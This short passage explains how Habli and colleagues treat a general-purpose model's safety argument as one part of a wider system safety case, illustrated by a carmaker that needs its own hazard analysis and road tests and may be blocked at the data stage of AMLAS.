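Habli and colleagues include both kinds of evidence by treating the argument about a general-purpose model as one part of the safety case for the system that uses it. Suppose a carmaker wants to replace its detector with a general model that interprets images and text. The developer's evidence that the model cannot help to build weapons does not show how often it misses pedestrians, so the carmaker needs its own hazard analysis, requirements and road tests. The carmaker may still be unable to complete the data stage of AMLAS if the developer does not disclose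 the training images.
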